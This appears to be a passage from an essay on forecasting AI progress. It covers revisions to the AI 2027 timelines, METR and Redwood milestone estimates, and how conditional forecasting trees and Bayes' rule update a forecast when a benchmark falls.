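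Correlation distorts a sum less than a product. Suppose seven gaps average 6 months each, with a standard deviation of 4 months. Their total averages 42 months whether or not they are correlated, but its standard deviation is about 11 months if they are independent and 28 if they are perfectly correlated. A common factor therefore makes very early and very late dates much more likely. One standard deviation below the average is 31 months with independent gaps and 14 with perfectly correlated ones. Lifland and Jurkovic drew their gaps with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too.

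The gaps are the weak part of the forecast. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters have a poor sense of what a job requires, so whenever AI closes the known gaps, people discover more. Someone replying in the same discussion concedes that people once made this mistake about chess, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. If the objection is right, Lifland's 5.5 months for anything overlooked is too short. His own range was 1 to 30 months, and the top of that range is about two years longer than his estimate.

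Later revisions show how much these forecasts depend on judgment. In May 2025, changes to the model moved Lifland's median from December 2028 to March 2030. He and Jurkovic also reported a bug that had made the original date about nine months too early. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a slightly different target, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this would require a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one year. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

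By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They added two measures that are closer to the event they forecast and so leave fewer gaps to guess: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. For the second, they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months (invented figures), they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

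In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) combined many milestones into one "pace of progress". They found that measurable progress had run at 65% of the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. A single pace makes sense only if the milestones move more or less together. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. This effect came early even though the benchmarks that were supposed to signal it were late. All the forecasters involved now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

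If METR is right, the gap between benchmarks and useful research was smaller than the scenario assumed. Naam concludes that it was larger, because OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show models completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. Both could be right, since a company can speed up a lot by giving models only the tasks that suit them. But the method requires a single number for the gap, and the evidence does not yet show whether the scenario's number was too large or too small.

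### What a fallen milestone should change

A different approach is to ask which future events would change the forecast most. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with "conditional trees". A tree has the outcome of interest at its root and earlier events as branches. For each event, the forecaster estimates the probability of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. An event is worth watching if these two probabilities differ widely and the forecaster isn't nearly certain whether it will happen.

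Take a dangerous ability that no model has shown. One view is that it lies on the common factor and has an 80% chance of appearing within two years. The other is that it belongs to a separate class and has a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives the first view 60% and the second 40% arrives at

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

or 52%. Then models pass a hard test that has nothing obvious to do with the danger. On the common-factor view, the chance of this was 70%, because general ability was rising anyway. On the separate-class view it was 20%, because hard abilities tend to need their own breakthroughs. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on the common factor is

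(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

The forecast rises by 17 points to about 69% (0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1), without any direct evidence about the dangerous ability.

If developers had trained their models specifically for that test, someone who believes in separate abilities would have expected success almost as much as anyone else, say with a 60% chance. Heavy training can produce a pass as easily in a "contingent" world as in a "deep" one. Success would then raise the weight on the common factor only to 0.42/0.66, or 64%, and the forecast to 55%.

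The tree also needs a branch for failure. If models had failed the first test, the forecast would have dropped to 35%. Success and failure were equally likely beforehand, so the forecaster could expect the forecast to move about 17 points up or down. If models had failed the test that developers trained for, the forecast would have dropped to 47%, and the expected movement was only about 3 points. The first test is five times as informative, even though models had a fair chance of passing either.

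Outsiders often don't know whether developers trained for a test. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that they did, the chance of success on the separate-class view is 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%, and the forecast after a success is 61%. Public information about training data would therefore change the forecast by several points, more than the second test did in total.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second hard test with the same likelihoods falls. If the two results are independent on each view, the weight on the common factor rises from 84% to 95%. But if both tests fell to one new model, or to one improvement in how models keep notes, the second success was likely on either view once the first had happened. If its probability was then 95% on the common-factor view and 70% on the other, the weight rises only to 88%.

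However many unrelated tests fall, this forecast can never exceed 80%, because they only help to decide between the two views. Going higher requires evidence about the dangerous task itself, such as success at an easier version of it. (A fallen test might also show that general ability is higher than the forecaster thought, which would be a reason to raise the 80%.)

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about AI and human extinction, and collected 75 questions whose answers the interviewees said would change their minds. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts. The questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This comparison is based on how much the eight forecasters said they would change their minds. They may react differently when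 the events happen, and nobody can yet check whether changing their minds that much would be right.

AI forecasters could in principle fill in thousands of branches. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional forecasts also don't establish causes. Models may become able to solve hard puzzles and carry out cyberattacks in the same year because developers spent more on both. A forecast linking the two would be good enough for a warning, but a regulator couldn't infer from it whether less training on puzzles would have made models less dangerous.

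The most useful milestones to watch are those for which the two views lead to different predictions. In late 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked for such milestones when it examined Anthropic's expectation of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood put the chance of this at about 6%. The share of code that AI writes was a bad choice of milestone, because it could be high on either view. Claude already wrote a fairly large share of Anthropic's code, but staff reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

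Redwood Research instead worked backwards from Anthropic's date to the milestones that should precede it. To meet that date, models would have to succeed more often than not, by September 2026, at engineering tasks that take a person many months. Redwood itself expected that by early 2027 they would manage tasks that take a person about a full working day. In November, METR measured recent public models at about a working week on tidy benchmark tasks. Redwood's rule of thumb is to halve that figure for real engineering, which gives two or three days. Progress has been somewhat faster than Redwood expected but far slower than Anthropic's date required.
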